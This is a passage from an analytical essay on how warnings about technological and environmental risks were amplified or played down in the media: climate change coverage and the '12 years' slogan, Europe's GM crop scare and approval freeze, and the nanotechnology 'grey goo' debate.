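Lewandowsky also holds that uncertainty about the climate is a reason to worry more. This follows if damage grows faster than temperature. Suppose, for illustration, that damage equals the square of the warming. Three degrees for certain would cause 9 units of damage. An equal chance of two or four degrees would cause (4 + 16) / 2 = 10 units on average, although the expected warming is the same. Under this assumption, the uncertainty that contrarians presented as a reason to wait is a reason to act sooner.

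### The label "alarmist"

Climate sceptics have called scientists "alarmists" since at least the late 1980s, and Brysse and colleagues note that the accusation became more frequent after the IPCC's 2007 report, even though the evidence for human influence had grown. Sceptics often claimed that scientists were exaggerating to attract media attention and research money, which is the climate version of the hype reading.

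Sceptics' favourite quotation came from the climatologist Stephen Schneider, who seemed to admit that scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements" and hide their doubts. The full passage describes a dilemma between the scientist's duty to tell the whole truth, including every caveat, and the wish to win public support in a news culture that has no time for caveats. Schneider ended by saying that each scientist must balance effectiveness and honesty, adding "I hope that means being both". The shortened version is a caricature, but the full passage gives no guidance for when the two conflict.

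An "alarmist" warning is one that goes beyond the evidence, so people can check whether the label is accurate. The climatologist James Risbey examined scientists' use of words such as "catastrophic", "irreversible" and "urgent", and judged that the findings justified them. Comparisons of old projections with later measurements have also shown the IPCC to be accurate or too mild more often than too alarming. Nobody can yet make that comparison for warnings of human extinction from AI, so the label "doomer" is harder to refute or support than "alarmist".

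### From 45 percent to 12 years

The IPCC published *Global Warming of 1.5°C* on 8 October 2018. The 1.5°C limit, measured from pre-industrial levels, is the lower of the two in the 2015 Paris climate agreement. The IPCC said that warming would "likely" reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least two in three.

The other describes what the world would have to do to stay within the limit. In computer-modelled pathways with "no or limited overshoot" of 1.5°C, net carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach zero around 2050. In the middle half of these pathways, the cut by 2030 ranges from 40 to 60 percent. In pathways that stay below 2°C, it is about 25 percent. The 45 percent figure therefore depends on the chosen limit, how far the world may temporarily exceed it, and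 the models used.

On the same day, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called the report an "ear-splitting wake-up call" and said that "we are running out of time" (*Statement by the Secretary-General on the IPCC Special Report*, 2018). The Guardian reported in its headline that the world had 12 years to limit a climate change "catastrophe". Discover magazine ran the headline *Dire New UN Climate Change Report Says Earth Has 12 Years to Take Action* (Dengler) above an article that correctly reported the range from 2030 to 2052. Another outlet, quoted by Carbon Brief, used the phrase "barely 10 years".

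Wagner and Samaras's *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?* describes how young people on school strikes and supporters of the Green New Deal, an American plan for public investment in clean energy and jobs, adopted the 12-year deadline. In January 2019 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress, told an audience that the world would end in 12 years if people did not address climate change. She later said that nobody should have taken this literally. The Green New Deal resolution she introduced a few weeks after her January remark was much closer to the source. It gave the IPCC's figure of a 40 to 60 percent cut in emissions by 2030, though it presented the middle half of a set of model results as a requirement.

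*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the 12 years to the first statement, which gave a range of 2030 to 2052. In 2018 that range was 12 to 34 years away, and the slogan kept only the lower figure. The date of the 45 percent cut also gives 12 years, which must have helped the slogan catch on. Either way, the slogan also changed the outcome, since the IPCC had described risks that increase with each half degree and no point at which the world ends.

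In one respect, the slogan "twelve years to act" understated the urgency, because people could reasonably take it to mean that cuts could begin near the end of that period. The cuts were due by 2030, and the IPCC wrote that emissions had to start falling "well before" then. If emissions in 2018 had been no higher than in 2010, a steady decline of 4.9 percent a year for 12 years would have achieved the 45 percent cut. Waiting six years would have raised the required decline to 9.5 percent a year.

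Asayama and colleagues see the deadline as the last in a series of translations. Governments promised in 1992 to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, then expressed danger as a temperature, the temperature as a remaining budget of carbon dioxide, and the budget as time left. The researchers understand the appeal, since a deadline means more to most people than gigatonnes do. But they expect politicians to respond by extending it, for example by allowing a temporary overshoot or by reflecting sunlight away from the earth. They also expect the claim to alienate people who were not already worried, and to discredit climate science when 2030 passes without the collapse of civilisation. They wanted the IPCC to contradict the slogan openly. One of the report's lead authors, Myles Allen, warned protesters about it in 2019, but most of his colleagues kept quiet.

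The commentary by Asayama and colleagues gives no data to support its predictions about politics. *Don't kill climate deadlines* (HotWhopper, 2019), a blogger's reply, argues that science's usual opponents will attack it whatever happens, that governments are to blame for missed deadlines, and that people respond better to near deadlines than to distant ones. Journalists did not invent the idea of a deadline. Researchers from Utrecht and Oxford published a study of the "point of no return" for climate action, and one of them spoke of "strict deadlines" in the University of Oxford's announcement. Because 2030 is still ahead, nobody can yet check whether the slogan will damage trust as Asayama and colleagues fear.

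### Did coverage delay or speed climate law?

Boykoff and Boykoff concluded that false balance gave the US government political room to delay action, though they denied a simple causal link. The Columbia Journalism Review was later blunter, blaming poor journalism for public ignorance that let politicians and companies avoid acting.

The argument depends on the public having been misinformed, and the evidence for that is mixed. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, polls as late as 2016 found that only half of Americans believed humans were causing climate change. But an earlier post on Inkstain cites the political scientist Roger Pielke, who pointed to repeated surveys in which the public accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate, with serious consequences. If most voters already agreed with the scientists, ignorance cannot have been the main obstacle to climate policy.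 Balanced coverage could still have made climate change seem less urgent, and politicians can ignore a problem that voters believe in but rarely think about.

The timing also complicates the claim that balanced coverage explains the American government's inaction. Newspapers turned to balance in 1990, but the government was already resisting binding limits at that year's climate conference in Geneva. Boykoff and Boykoff report that officials replaced scientists as the most frequently cited sources in 1989 and 1990. To some extent, then, reporters were balancing scientists against the government itself.

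Cost and party politics also affected climate policy. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0, in the Byrd–Hagel resolution, against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution was based on cost and fairness and did not dispute the science, so it is not clear that better reporting of the science would have changed any votes. In 2010 a bill to cap emissions passed by the House of Representatives failed in the Senate. Coverage that year, after hackers released climate scientists' emails, was the least accurate in McAllister and colleagues' sample, but 82 percent of the articles across the five countries still reported human influence correctly. Congress passed a large climate law in 2022 with no Republican votes, and its passage followed a change in which party held power more closely than any change in newspaper coverage.

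The effect of lobbying is harder to separate from that of coverage, because some lobbying worked through the press. The 1998 plan aimed to influence politicians through news stories that raised doubts about climate science. A statistical study that held lobbying constant would therefore remove part of the effect of coverage, while one that ignored lobbying would credit newspapers with what the oil industry achieved by other means. The plan shows that people with money at stake thought coverage mattered, but not that they were right.

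Comparisons between countries give a little evidence about whether news coverage shapes policy. A study by Maxwell Boykoff, summarised by McAllister and colleagues, found that American newspapers diverged significantly from the scientific consensus in 2003 and 2004, while British ones did not between 2003 and 2006. Britain passed a law with binding emissions targets in 2008. But British party leaders were competing to look green at the time, which could explain both the law and the newspapers' tone.

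Britain also provides the best evidence that the slogan helped policy. In 2019, after months of school strikes and protests by the group Extinction Rebellion, Parliament declared a climate emergency, and in June it committed the country to net zero emissions by 2050. The sharpened warning seems to have made this easier, but the IPCC's hedged report had started the process by itself. The government asked its official climate advisers about a stricter target in October 2018, a week after the report and before the largest protests. The advisers had a proposal ready by May, and the existing law needed little more than a new number. In the United States, where the slogan was at least as prominent, the Green New Deal resolution had no similar advisory process or law behind it, and it failed in the Senate without a single vote in favour.

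The protests may have made the British vote quicker and easier, but on this evidence the slogan sped up a law that was already coming and could not produce one where there weren't enough votes. The case that false balance caused delay is a little stronger, because it lasted more than a decade and served an organised interest. Even so, American newspapers had largely corrected it years before Congress acted.

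## Genetically modified crops: public alarm and Europe's approval freeze

In Europe, the public and much of the press were more alarmed about genetically modified (GM) crops than most scientific bodies were, whereas American newspapers for years made less of climate change than scientists did. Scientists make these crops by inserting a gene, often from another species, for example to help a plant resist insects or survive weedkiller. Major academies accept that the resulting food is as safe as any other, according to *The state of the 'GMO' debate*. The European Union (EU) nevertheless approved no new GM products between October 1998 and May 2004, and much of the law from that period still applies.

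### Beef, soya and lost trust

In the early 1990s British shoppers could buy cheese made with an enzyme from GM yeast, and from 1995 two supermarket chains sold GM tomato paste. In *The 'Great GM Food Debate'*, a study for the British Parliament, Durant and Lindsey (2000) found that consumers received both fairly well and that press coverage of biotechnology had been mostly positive since 1973. GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, complained in a 2005 letter, *Media coverage and public attitudes to GM food*, that newspapers spent most of the 1990s printing uncritical stories about miracle crops. If so, the press amplified the promise of GM crops before it turned to the danger.

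Two events in 1996 changed the public mood. In March the health minister, Stephen Dorrell, announced that people had caught a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, most likely from cattle with BSE ("mad cow disease"). Officials had spent years assuring the public that British beef was safe. In the autumn, North American soya and maize began to arrive with GM and ordinary crops mixed together. Shoppers could choose not to buy GM tomato paste, but they could not avoid the unlabelled soya in a large share of processed food.

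BSE was unrelated to GM food, but it contributed to distrust of it by making people less willing to accept reassurance about GM food. In January 1999, a quarter of newspaper articles on GM food also mentioned BSE.

### Pusztai's 150 seconds

Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, was feeding rats potatoes that carried a snowdrop gene for a lectin, a protein that can deter insects. Nobody planned to sell these potatoes, because the aim was to develop safety tests for other GM foods. On 10 August 1998 the television programme *World in Action* broadcast an interview with Pusztai recorded seven weeks earlier.

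Pusztai later explained the interview to a committee of MPs (UK Parliament, *Minutes of Evidence Taken Before the Science and Technology Committee*, 1999). In his 150 seconds on screen, he had called for better testing, citing his own experiments as the reason for his concern, and had said he believed GM technology could be made to work. But he had also called it "very, very unfair to use our fellow citizens as guinea-pigs". When an MP asked what evidence he had for that, he answered that scientists had published only one peer-reviewed feeding study. His most striking remark therefore rested on a gap in the research, but viewers heard it next to an account of rats that had grown poorly, so some of the distortion happened before any newspaper reported the story.

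In its press release on the day of the broadcast, the institute wrongly stated that the potatoes carried a gene from the jack bean, whose lectin is toxic to mammals. The Rowett had never fed such potatoes to rats. Pusztai told MPs that he did not see the release until 14 August. By then the institute's director, Philip James, had suspended him and, by Pusztai's account, had publicly said that Pusztai was the one who got muddled. The mistake first made the warning more alarming and then made it easy to dismiss, since anyone would expect a known poison to harm rats.

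The experiments were weak. Six referees examined them for the Royal Society's *Review of data on possible toxicity of GM potatoes* (1999). The GM potatoes contained almost 20 percent less protein than ordinary ones, so in the long trial the researchers gave the rats eating them extra protein. Either the lower protein content or the supplement could have affected the rats. The researchers also apparently knew which rats ate which diet when they took the measurements. The Royal Society said that nobody should draw any conclusions from the work.

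Pusztai's best reply was that he had found about 50 statistically significant differences where chance would produce about six. That is a good argument against chance, but it is weakened because measurements on the same underfed rat tend to be abnormal together. It also does not show whether the cause was the gene, the missing protein or the supplement. In October 1999 *The Lancet*, a medical journal, published some of the data, on changes in the rats' guts. Its editor, Richard Horton, said publication was "not a vindication" of Pusztai's earlier claims, according to a press report posted by IATP, an American institute for farm and trade policy.

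British experts did not all agree, however. In May 1999 the British Medical Association called for an open-ended ban on introducing GM crops and food (Farmers Weekly's *Pusztai's GM work flawed*). That same month, the government's chief medical officer and chief scientific adviser found no evidence that the technology was inherently harmful (edie's *UK government announces new biotech measures*).

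### The newspapers in February 1999

On 12 February 1999, *The Guardian* published a statement by 22 scientists who supported Pusztai. GM food then led the national news for more than a week. Durant and Lindsey studied eleven newspapers from January to June and found that whether a paper was campaigning on the issue mattered more than whether it was a tabloid or a broadsheet. The table compares headlines on the same subjects.

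| Subject | Campaigning newspaper | Non-campaigning newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| The scientists' statement | *The Independent*: "GM food critic is vindicated" | *The Times*: "Scientists back critic of gene modified potatoes" |
| The prime minister says he eats GM food | *Daily Mirror*: "The Prime Monster" | *The Daily Telegraph*: "Blair gives his blessing to GM foods" |
| A report on farmland wildlife | *The Guardian*: "Gene crops could spell extinction for birds" | *The Times*: "Wildlife risk to be investigated" |

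Durant and Lindsey link the "Frankenstein food" label to the campaigning papers, but *The Daily Telegraph*, which they class as non-campaigning, also used it in headlines.

The *Mirror* went much further than Pusztai, warning that in humans the effects seen in rats "could lead to more cancer cases". Three days later the minister Jeff Rooker told MPs that the GM foods on sale were tomato paste, soya and maize (Hansard, 1999). Shoppers who gave up GM food because of the rat experiments were avoiding products that Pusztai had not tested. *The Guardian* wrongly reported that the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, had owned the company with the patent on a gene in Pusztai's potatoes, and its editor apologised the next day.

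Specialists had little part in the early coverage. Political journalists wrote 45 percent of the news articles on 11 and 12 February and science journalists wrote none, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Science in the Media*.

Companies reacted faster than legislators. Marks & Spencer banned GM ingredients in March 1999, and Sainsbury's, Safeway and Tesco followed, according to *Exploring the GMO narrative through labeling*. The government tightened many of its rules, and organic farming boomed. Durant and Lindsey do not think the press alone caused this. The *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Express* were competing for readers and campaigned on GM food because they expected readers to agree. Durant and Lindsey think that by then some other event could have set off the coverage too.

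Careful reassurance did not always calm the press. When the Royal Society reported in February 2002 that there was no evidence of GM food harming people, the *Daily Telegraph* headline was "Fears for babies from GM milk". In the opinion piece *GM food*, Gilland (2002) blames the Royal Society for highlighting hypothetical concerns to improve its public standing. That may be unfair to scientists who were stating what they did not know, but the episode shows that hedges can make a story more alarming when the main finding is reassuring, because they are then the only frightening part.

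### Which attitudes recovered

Frewer, Miles and Marsh (2002), in *The media and genetically modified foods*, had the kind of data that studies of amplification usually lack. They had measured British attitudes before, during and after the heavy reporting of spring 1999, and could check whether opinion moved as the framework suggests. It did so for one attitude out of three:

- Perceived risk rose as coverage increased and fell as it died down.
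- Perceived benefit fell and did not recover.
- Trust in the institutions that regulate food did not change.

Frewer and colleagues describe the loss of perceived benefit as apparently permanent. A later review, *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently*, makes the weaker claim that it lasted at least a year after the first reports. Before 1996, most British people thought the benefits of GM food slightly outweighed the risks, so a small lasting drop in perceived benefit could turn approval into disapproval even after the fear had gone. After Fukushima, acceptance of nuclear power also fell more because people saw less benefit in it than because they saw more risk.

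The finding about trust is surprising in a country that had just been through the BSE crisis. Perhaps trust was already too low to fall much further, since a poll in early 1999 found that most people did not trust ministers to make the right decisions on food safety. People may also have blamed companies and politicians rather than regulators.

The study could not isolate the effect of coverage because the whole country saw the news at once, leaving no comparison group. Supermarkets were also removing GM ingredients during the same months, so fear may have subsided partly because the food was gone. Its removal would also have left shoppers with no benefits to notice.

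### Five governments and a freeze

The EU's halt to approvals began before the British newspapers took up the subject. Austria and Luxembourg had banned a GM maize in 1997, and the last approval came in October 1998, four months before the *Guardian* statement. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM food and tracing it through the supply chain.

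Five of the fifteen governments could block approvals because member states' votes were weighted. Blocking a decision took 26 of the 87 votes. France and Italy had ten each, Greece five, Denmark three and Luxembourg two, for a total of 30. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could still approve a product when ministers were deadlocked, as it had done with a type of maize in 1997, but it chose not to for more than five years. People call the freeze "de facto" because no law ever imposed it.

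Britain was not one of the five, and Tony Blair's government resisted calls for a moratorium. So the distorted reports about Pusztai's potatoes can explain the tighter British rules and the supermarkets' decisions much better than they can explain the European freeze. Other countries had food scares of their own, and Green parties had recently joined the governments of France, Germany and Italy. The five governments' stated condition was also modest compared with the headlines. They asked for labelling and tracing, which the mixed soya cargoes had made impossible, but not for proof that GM food was harmless. The EU adopted labelling and tracing rules in 2003, and in May 2004 the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for import.

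### Why the United States kept planting

American farmers planted GM crops throughout the freeze, and GM varieties now account for more than 90 percent of the country's maize and soya. The United States had alarming stories too. An American professor coined "Frankenfood" in a letter to the *New York Times* in 1992. In May 1999, a laboratory study found that pollen from GM maize could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars. The next year, a GM maize approved only for animal feed turned up in taco shells, and manufacturers recalled them. Each story led to some bad publicity and new research or a recall, but none stopped approvals.

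In Britain the dominant frame in February 1999 was food safety, and BSE had given people a recent reason to doubt official assurances. The United States had no comparable scandal. American regulators treated a GM plant much like any other new variety and judged the product, while EU law singled out the method used to produce it. American food companies did not have to label GM ingredients, so most shoppers never had to decide whether to buy them. (Congress passed a disclosure law in 2016, which became compulsory in 2022.) Federal agencies made the decisions, and no group of states could veto them. In Britain the opposition demanded a moratorium in early 1999, which turned the subject into a party dispute.

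Comparing the United States with Europe cannot show which difference between them mattered most. American farmers and seed companies also earned money from these crops, while European consumers mainly saw them as imports. Americans had doubts about the crops too, despite the lack of a backlash, but those doubts had fewer ways to become policy. *The state of the 'GMO' debate* cites a 2015 Pew Research Center survey that found a wide gap between American scientists and the public on GM food.

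The American approach also had scientific critics. In evidence to MPs in 1999, the Rowett argued that US procedures were not rigorous enough for future crops. For example, companies often tested a version of the new protein made in bacteria, although the protein may behave differently when a plant makes it.

### Rules that outlasted the alarm

In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles trade disputes. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused "undue delay" in approvals through a general moratorium, and that bans in six member states lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe.

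The victory did little for GM farming in Europe. Only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, is grown there commercially, mostly in Spain and Portugal. In 2015 the EU let national governments ban cultivation for reasons other than health and environmental risk, such as farm policy or economic effects, and 17 countries banned it across their whole territory. Meanwhile, European farmers feed their animals millions of tonnes of imported GM soya.

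Public worry about GM farming had been declining for a decade when governments were adopting their bans. According to *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*, EU surveys found that 30 percent of people worried about GM organisms in farming in 2002 and 19 percent in 2011. Concern about GM ingredients in food also seems to have fallen, from 66 percent in 2010 to 27 percent in 2019, but that drop is probably exaggerated. GM ingredients ranked sixth of 17 food worries in 2010 and eighth of 15 in 2019, and such a small change in rank suggests that the surveys asked the question differently.

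In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM rules also covered gene-edited plants, whose existing genes scientists alter, often without adding any from another species. After eight years of negotiation, the European Parliament approved looser rules on 17 June 2026. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) describes the law's two categories. NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and after a check the law treats them like conventional plants. NGT-2 plants have more extensive changes and stay under the existing GM rules. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports that the law will apply two years after it enters into force, so not before the summer of 2028.

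At Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate weedkiller or produce insecticide cannot qualify as NGT-1. Those were the main traits of the first GM crops, so the plants that Europeans objected to in the 1990s remain under the strict rules.

### Panic or fair questions?

On one reading, panic deprived Europe of useful crops. The evidence for harm was a flawed experiment on potatoes that were never sold, and most scientific bodies found no danger in the GM foods on the market. Crops already on sale or well advanced in development outside the EU include low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize. People outside Europe may also have been harmed. During a food crisis in 2002, Zambia refused American GM maize, partly because of health fears and partly to protect its exports to Europe. A coalition of 30 farming and food organisations welcomed the 2026 law, according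 to *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026), published by ISAAA, a group that promotes biotechnology.

On the other reading, the public asked fair questions that risk assessment left out. An assessor could establish that GM soya was safe to eat without considering whether people should be able to refuse it, or whether a few companies should own the patents on the seed. Surveys of GM opinion repeatedly find these concerns alongside safety. *Genetically modified foods and human health*, a 2026 review, attributes public concern less to evidence of toxicity than to pesticide use, uncertain regulation, media reporting and lost trust. The EU eventually accepted part of this argument, first with labels and then with the 2015 law. Critics think the EU has now gone back on this, and EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) reports their complaint that the new law fails farmers,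 consumers and plant breeders. The law allows patents on gene-edited plants, with safeguards for farmers' access, and does not require a GM label on food from NGT-1 plants.

Each reading explains part of the story. The panic reading fits the headlines, such as "Mutant crops could kill you", because the main theme in February 1999 was health, not patents. It is a poor explanation of what the five governments demanded. The second reading explains the demand for labels, but it explains less well why governments kept banning cultivation after the labels arrived. Anyone who accepts it must also concede that some of its best questions got a hearing because of a misleading health scare.

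People who wanted to avoid a repeat drew different lessons. The MPs who had questioned Pusztai urged universities to train scientists to deal with the media (Times Higher Education's *MPs urge scientists to resist media* (1999)). The experience also left nanotechnology researchers afraid that their field would be next. Durant and Lindsey thought better communication would not be enough. Newspapers had been able to campaign because government and industry had moved so far from public opinion, and that gap had opened in 1996, two years before Pusztai appeared on television.

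## Nanotechnology: the backlash that was feared and did not come

Nanotechnology is the making and use of materials at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). At that scale, the chemical and electrical properties of a familiar substance can change radically. By 2007 manufacturers were putting such materials into golf clubs, tennis rackets and food containers. A few years earlier, many promoters of the field had expected the public to reject it as Europeans had rejected GM crops. They most feared a story in which tiny robots consumed the world. No backlash came, but the story influenced which dangers scientists and officials were prepared to discuss.

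### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build things with atomic precision and no pollution. Making anything big enough to see would take enormous numbers of them, so they would first have to copy themselves. Drexler supposed that each copy took 1,000 seconds. The number of assemblers would then double every 1,000 seconds, and ten hours would allow 36 doublings:

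2³⁶ ≈ 68.7 billion

By Drexler's figures, the assemblers would weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two. The Earth's mass is about 6 × 10²¹ tonnes, which is less than 2⁷³, so growing from a ton to more than that mass would take 73 doublings, or about 20 hours.

The calculation assumes an unlimited supply of raw material, and Drexler added that the chemicals would run out long before then. He worried more about a machine that could feed on almost anything. Such replicators, he wrote, could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", and could easily be impossible to stop, "at least if we make no preparation". Enthusiasts called this the "grey goo" problem. Freitas, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, quoted the warning, including the condition about preparation, and proposed the more sober name "global ecophagy".

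For years few other people had heard of it. Philip Ball, in *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction*, dates its arrival in public consciousness to 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* proposing that some lines of research be given up. Joy spread the alarm, but he kept the condition about preparation when he quoted Drexler's passage.

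Later versions of the grey goo scenario were cruder. In 2002 Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a thriller about an out-of-control swarm of microscopic machines. On 27 April 2003 the Mail on Sunday ran the front-page headline "Charles: 'Grey Goo' Threat to the World" over a story about Prince Charles's concerns. Harry Kroto, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, accused the prince of "a complete disconnection from reality", and the chair of the House of Commons science committee reproached him for even mentioning grey goo. In July 2004 the prince wrote that he had never believed in grey goo. By then the idea had become embarrassing, so his denial does not settle whether the newspaper had misreported him.

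Journalists also learned about nanotechnology from one another. Julia Moore of the National Science Foundation gave an example in *New Technologies* (2003), a talk to American officials. A reporter who had telephoned for background had read Joy's essay, British headlines about the prince's "crusade", and a New York Times story announcing that the "great Gray Goo debate" had begun.

### The Drexler–Smalley exchange

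Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. He credited Drexler's book with drawing him into nanotechnology. But in Scientific American in September 2001, he argued that assemblers were physically impossible. He pictured an assembler as a robot with fingers that placed atoms one at a time. Because the fingers would be made of atoms, he wrote, they would be too fat to fit around a reaction and control every atom in it, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

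Rudy Baum's *Nanotechnology* (2003), a cover story in Chemical & Engineering News, contains four letters between Drexler and Smalley. Drexler complained that he had never proposed the fingers Smalley described. His machines, like enzymes, would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position without needing to grip each atom. Smalley apologised in case he had misrepresented Drexler, but insisted that his objection applied to molecules as well as atoms.

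He also challenged the comparison with enzymes. The enzymes we know work in water, and chemistry in water cannot make steel or silicon crystals. An assembler that relied on them could therefore build little beyond the materials found in living things. One that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries.

Drexler answered that he was describing a desktop factory with computers and conveyors, and no enzymes. Its machinery would prevent most unwanted reactions by holding molecules in exact positions. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that steering them to the right one takes something very much like an enzyme.

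The central disagreement was whether mechanical positioning alone gives enough control. Drexler relied on calculations from his 1992 book, and Smalley relied on what chemists knew about reactions. Neither could point to an experiment on an actual assembler. The New Atlantis (2004) concluded that the exchange had settled nothing and that the two men had talked past each other. Many scientists, officials and business leaders nevertheless saw it as a victory for Smalley.

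In his last letter, Smalley changed the subject. He had given a talk to about 700 school pupils near Houston and had read their 30 best essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek". Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and he found the pupils deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Thirty selected essays are weak evidence of public fear, and the children's fear has no bearing on whether anyone can build an assembler.

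Smalley thought frightening talk would make the field lose public support, while Drexler thought that reassuring people with "false claims of impossibility" would eventually expose researchers to a backlash.

### One phrase in an American law

While the two men argued, Congress was writing the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. The House version called for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's newer name for his idea, was technically feasible. If it was, the study would also estimate when it could be achieved and recommend research. Many nanoscientists protested. The final text, which became law in December 2003, instead called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", a process already known to chemists in which molecules arrange themselves into structures.

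Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, said the "legitimate scientific community" had no interest in Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions". The bill's wording changed before the magazine printed the letters on 1 December, so the printed exchange cannot have caused the change, although Smalley's earlier article may have contributed. Despite the change, a 2006 National Research Council review examined Drexler's proposals and concluded that nobody could reliably predict how well such manufacturing would work.

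A provision that would have produced an official assessment of the technology behind the warning was removed from the bill. This is unusually direct evidence that a warning's reputation affected a law. However, it does not separate the effect of grey goo from that of ordinary competition for research money, since scientists who made nanotubes did not want to share funding, or the name "nanotechnology", with research on assemblers.

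### Respectable and ridiculous fears

Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* (2003) treated public worry about the unknown effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment as reasonable, but said scientists considered the idea of nanorobot plagues ridiculous.

Promoters had been slow to accept even the reasonable worry. In March 2002 researchers at Rice told the US Environmental Protection Agency that engineered nanomaterials might accumulate in the body. That summer the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, proposed a halt to their production until scientists knew more. Promoters first responded with denial. When Greenpeace published a fairly mild report in July 2003 that did not demand a halt, Modzelewski called it "industrial terrorism".

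In May 2004 the insurance company Swiss Re compared the risks of nanotubes with those of asbestos. In July the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report that the British government had commissioned in June 2003, partly because of the headlines about the prince. According to *Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions and Communication* (Pidgeon, Harthorn and Satterfield, 2011), the report recommended that regulators treat substances in nano form as new chemicals and called for much more study of their possible toxicity. The report found nothing worth researching about grey goo.

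Critics of the industry also changed their position on grey goo. ETC Group listed it among its concerns in January 2003, but the group's *Nanotech News in Living Colour* (2004) treated it as a red herring and blamed promoters for putting it into circulation. ETC reported an internet search in which most pages about the "threat" came from promoters and scientists worried about public misunderstanding. The group had an obvious interest in that result.

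Drexler had meanwhile revised his own warning. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that manufacturing with nanoscale machines did not need free-roaming replicators, so nobody had a reason to do the difficult work of building one. They still thought a runaway replicator was physically possible, but considered weapons the more pressing danger. The Institute of Physics, which published the paper, announced it under the headline "Nanotechnology Pioneer Slays Grey Goo Myths". Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), from the organisation Drexler had co-founded, was more faithful to the paper. Many journalists reported that he had changed his mind, and the warning about weapons got much less attention.

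Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, wrote that he described the worst case in 1986 because he feared people would be too taken with the benefits, such as a cure for cancer, to consider the risks. He now thought the grey goo scenario had crowded out more serious issues. He also regretted the name, and wrote that the scenario would have had a lower profile if he had called it "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication".

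NISE Net's *Public Perception* likewise describes nightmares about nanotechnology as a smoke screen over sober concerns such as health and privacy. The order of events partly contradicts this, because the grey goo headlines helped bring about the British review that made nanoparticle toxicity an official concern. Drexler's concern about weapons is a better example of one that was crowded out. It depended on a technology that respectable people now regarded as fiction, so few people in the field had to answer it.

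### Nanophobia-phobia

Arie Rip, an early critic of the social amplification framework, studied what nanotechnologists believed about the public. In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), he calls such beliefs "folk theories", meaning generalisations that people in a field draw from some experience, rarely check, and use to decide what to do next.

One folk theory was the "wow-to-yuck" pattern, in which the public greets a new technology with enthusiasm and then turns on it. GM crops were the standard example. Vicki Colvin, who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice, used it in April 2003 when she told a congressional committee that nanotechnology had a "powerful lesson" to learn. According to the Center for Nanotechnology in Society's *Nanophobia-phobia?* (2006), Rip objected that genetic engineering had been debated critically from the start, in the 1970s. His correction is fair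 as general history, but British press coverage was mostly positive until the late 1990s, which gives the folk theory some support.

The other belief was that the public was already frightened, or soon would be. Rip thought scientists were projecting this fear, and called their condition "nanophobia-phobia". When *Prey* appeared, the German nanoscientist Wolfgang Heckl warned that calls from scared readers to American senators could affect funding. Insiders also expected a film of the book to set off a backlash, according to *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a post by the physicist Richard Jones on Soft Machines. Yet among the few people who had read *Prey*, more came away interested and positive about nanotechnology. Rip had seen the same mistake in 1982, when chemists thought the public was much more hostile to chemistry than it was.

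A mistaken belief can still affect budgets. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme, included money for "societal and ethical implications" from its launch in 2000. Schummer's *Societal and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology* attributes this partly to the lesson of GM food. The 2003 act also called for regular public discussion, such as citizens' panels. According to Mody's *The larger world of nano* (2008), research on nanotechnology's ethical, legal and social issues barely existed before 2003. By 2008 it had a journal and a professional society, and together with education and outreach it received about 4 percent of federal nanotechnology funding.

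Scientists' fear that the public would be frightened helped to secure this money. Some of it paid for surveys of public opinion, which did not find a frightened public.

### Scientists more worried than the public

Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, asked the public and nanotechnology researchers in the United States identically worded questions. They interviewed 1,015 adults by telephone, with a response rate of about 31 percent, and received postal replies from 363 researchers, with a response rate of about 40 percent. The researchers came from a list of about 1,000 whose recent work in the field others had cited at least five times.

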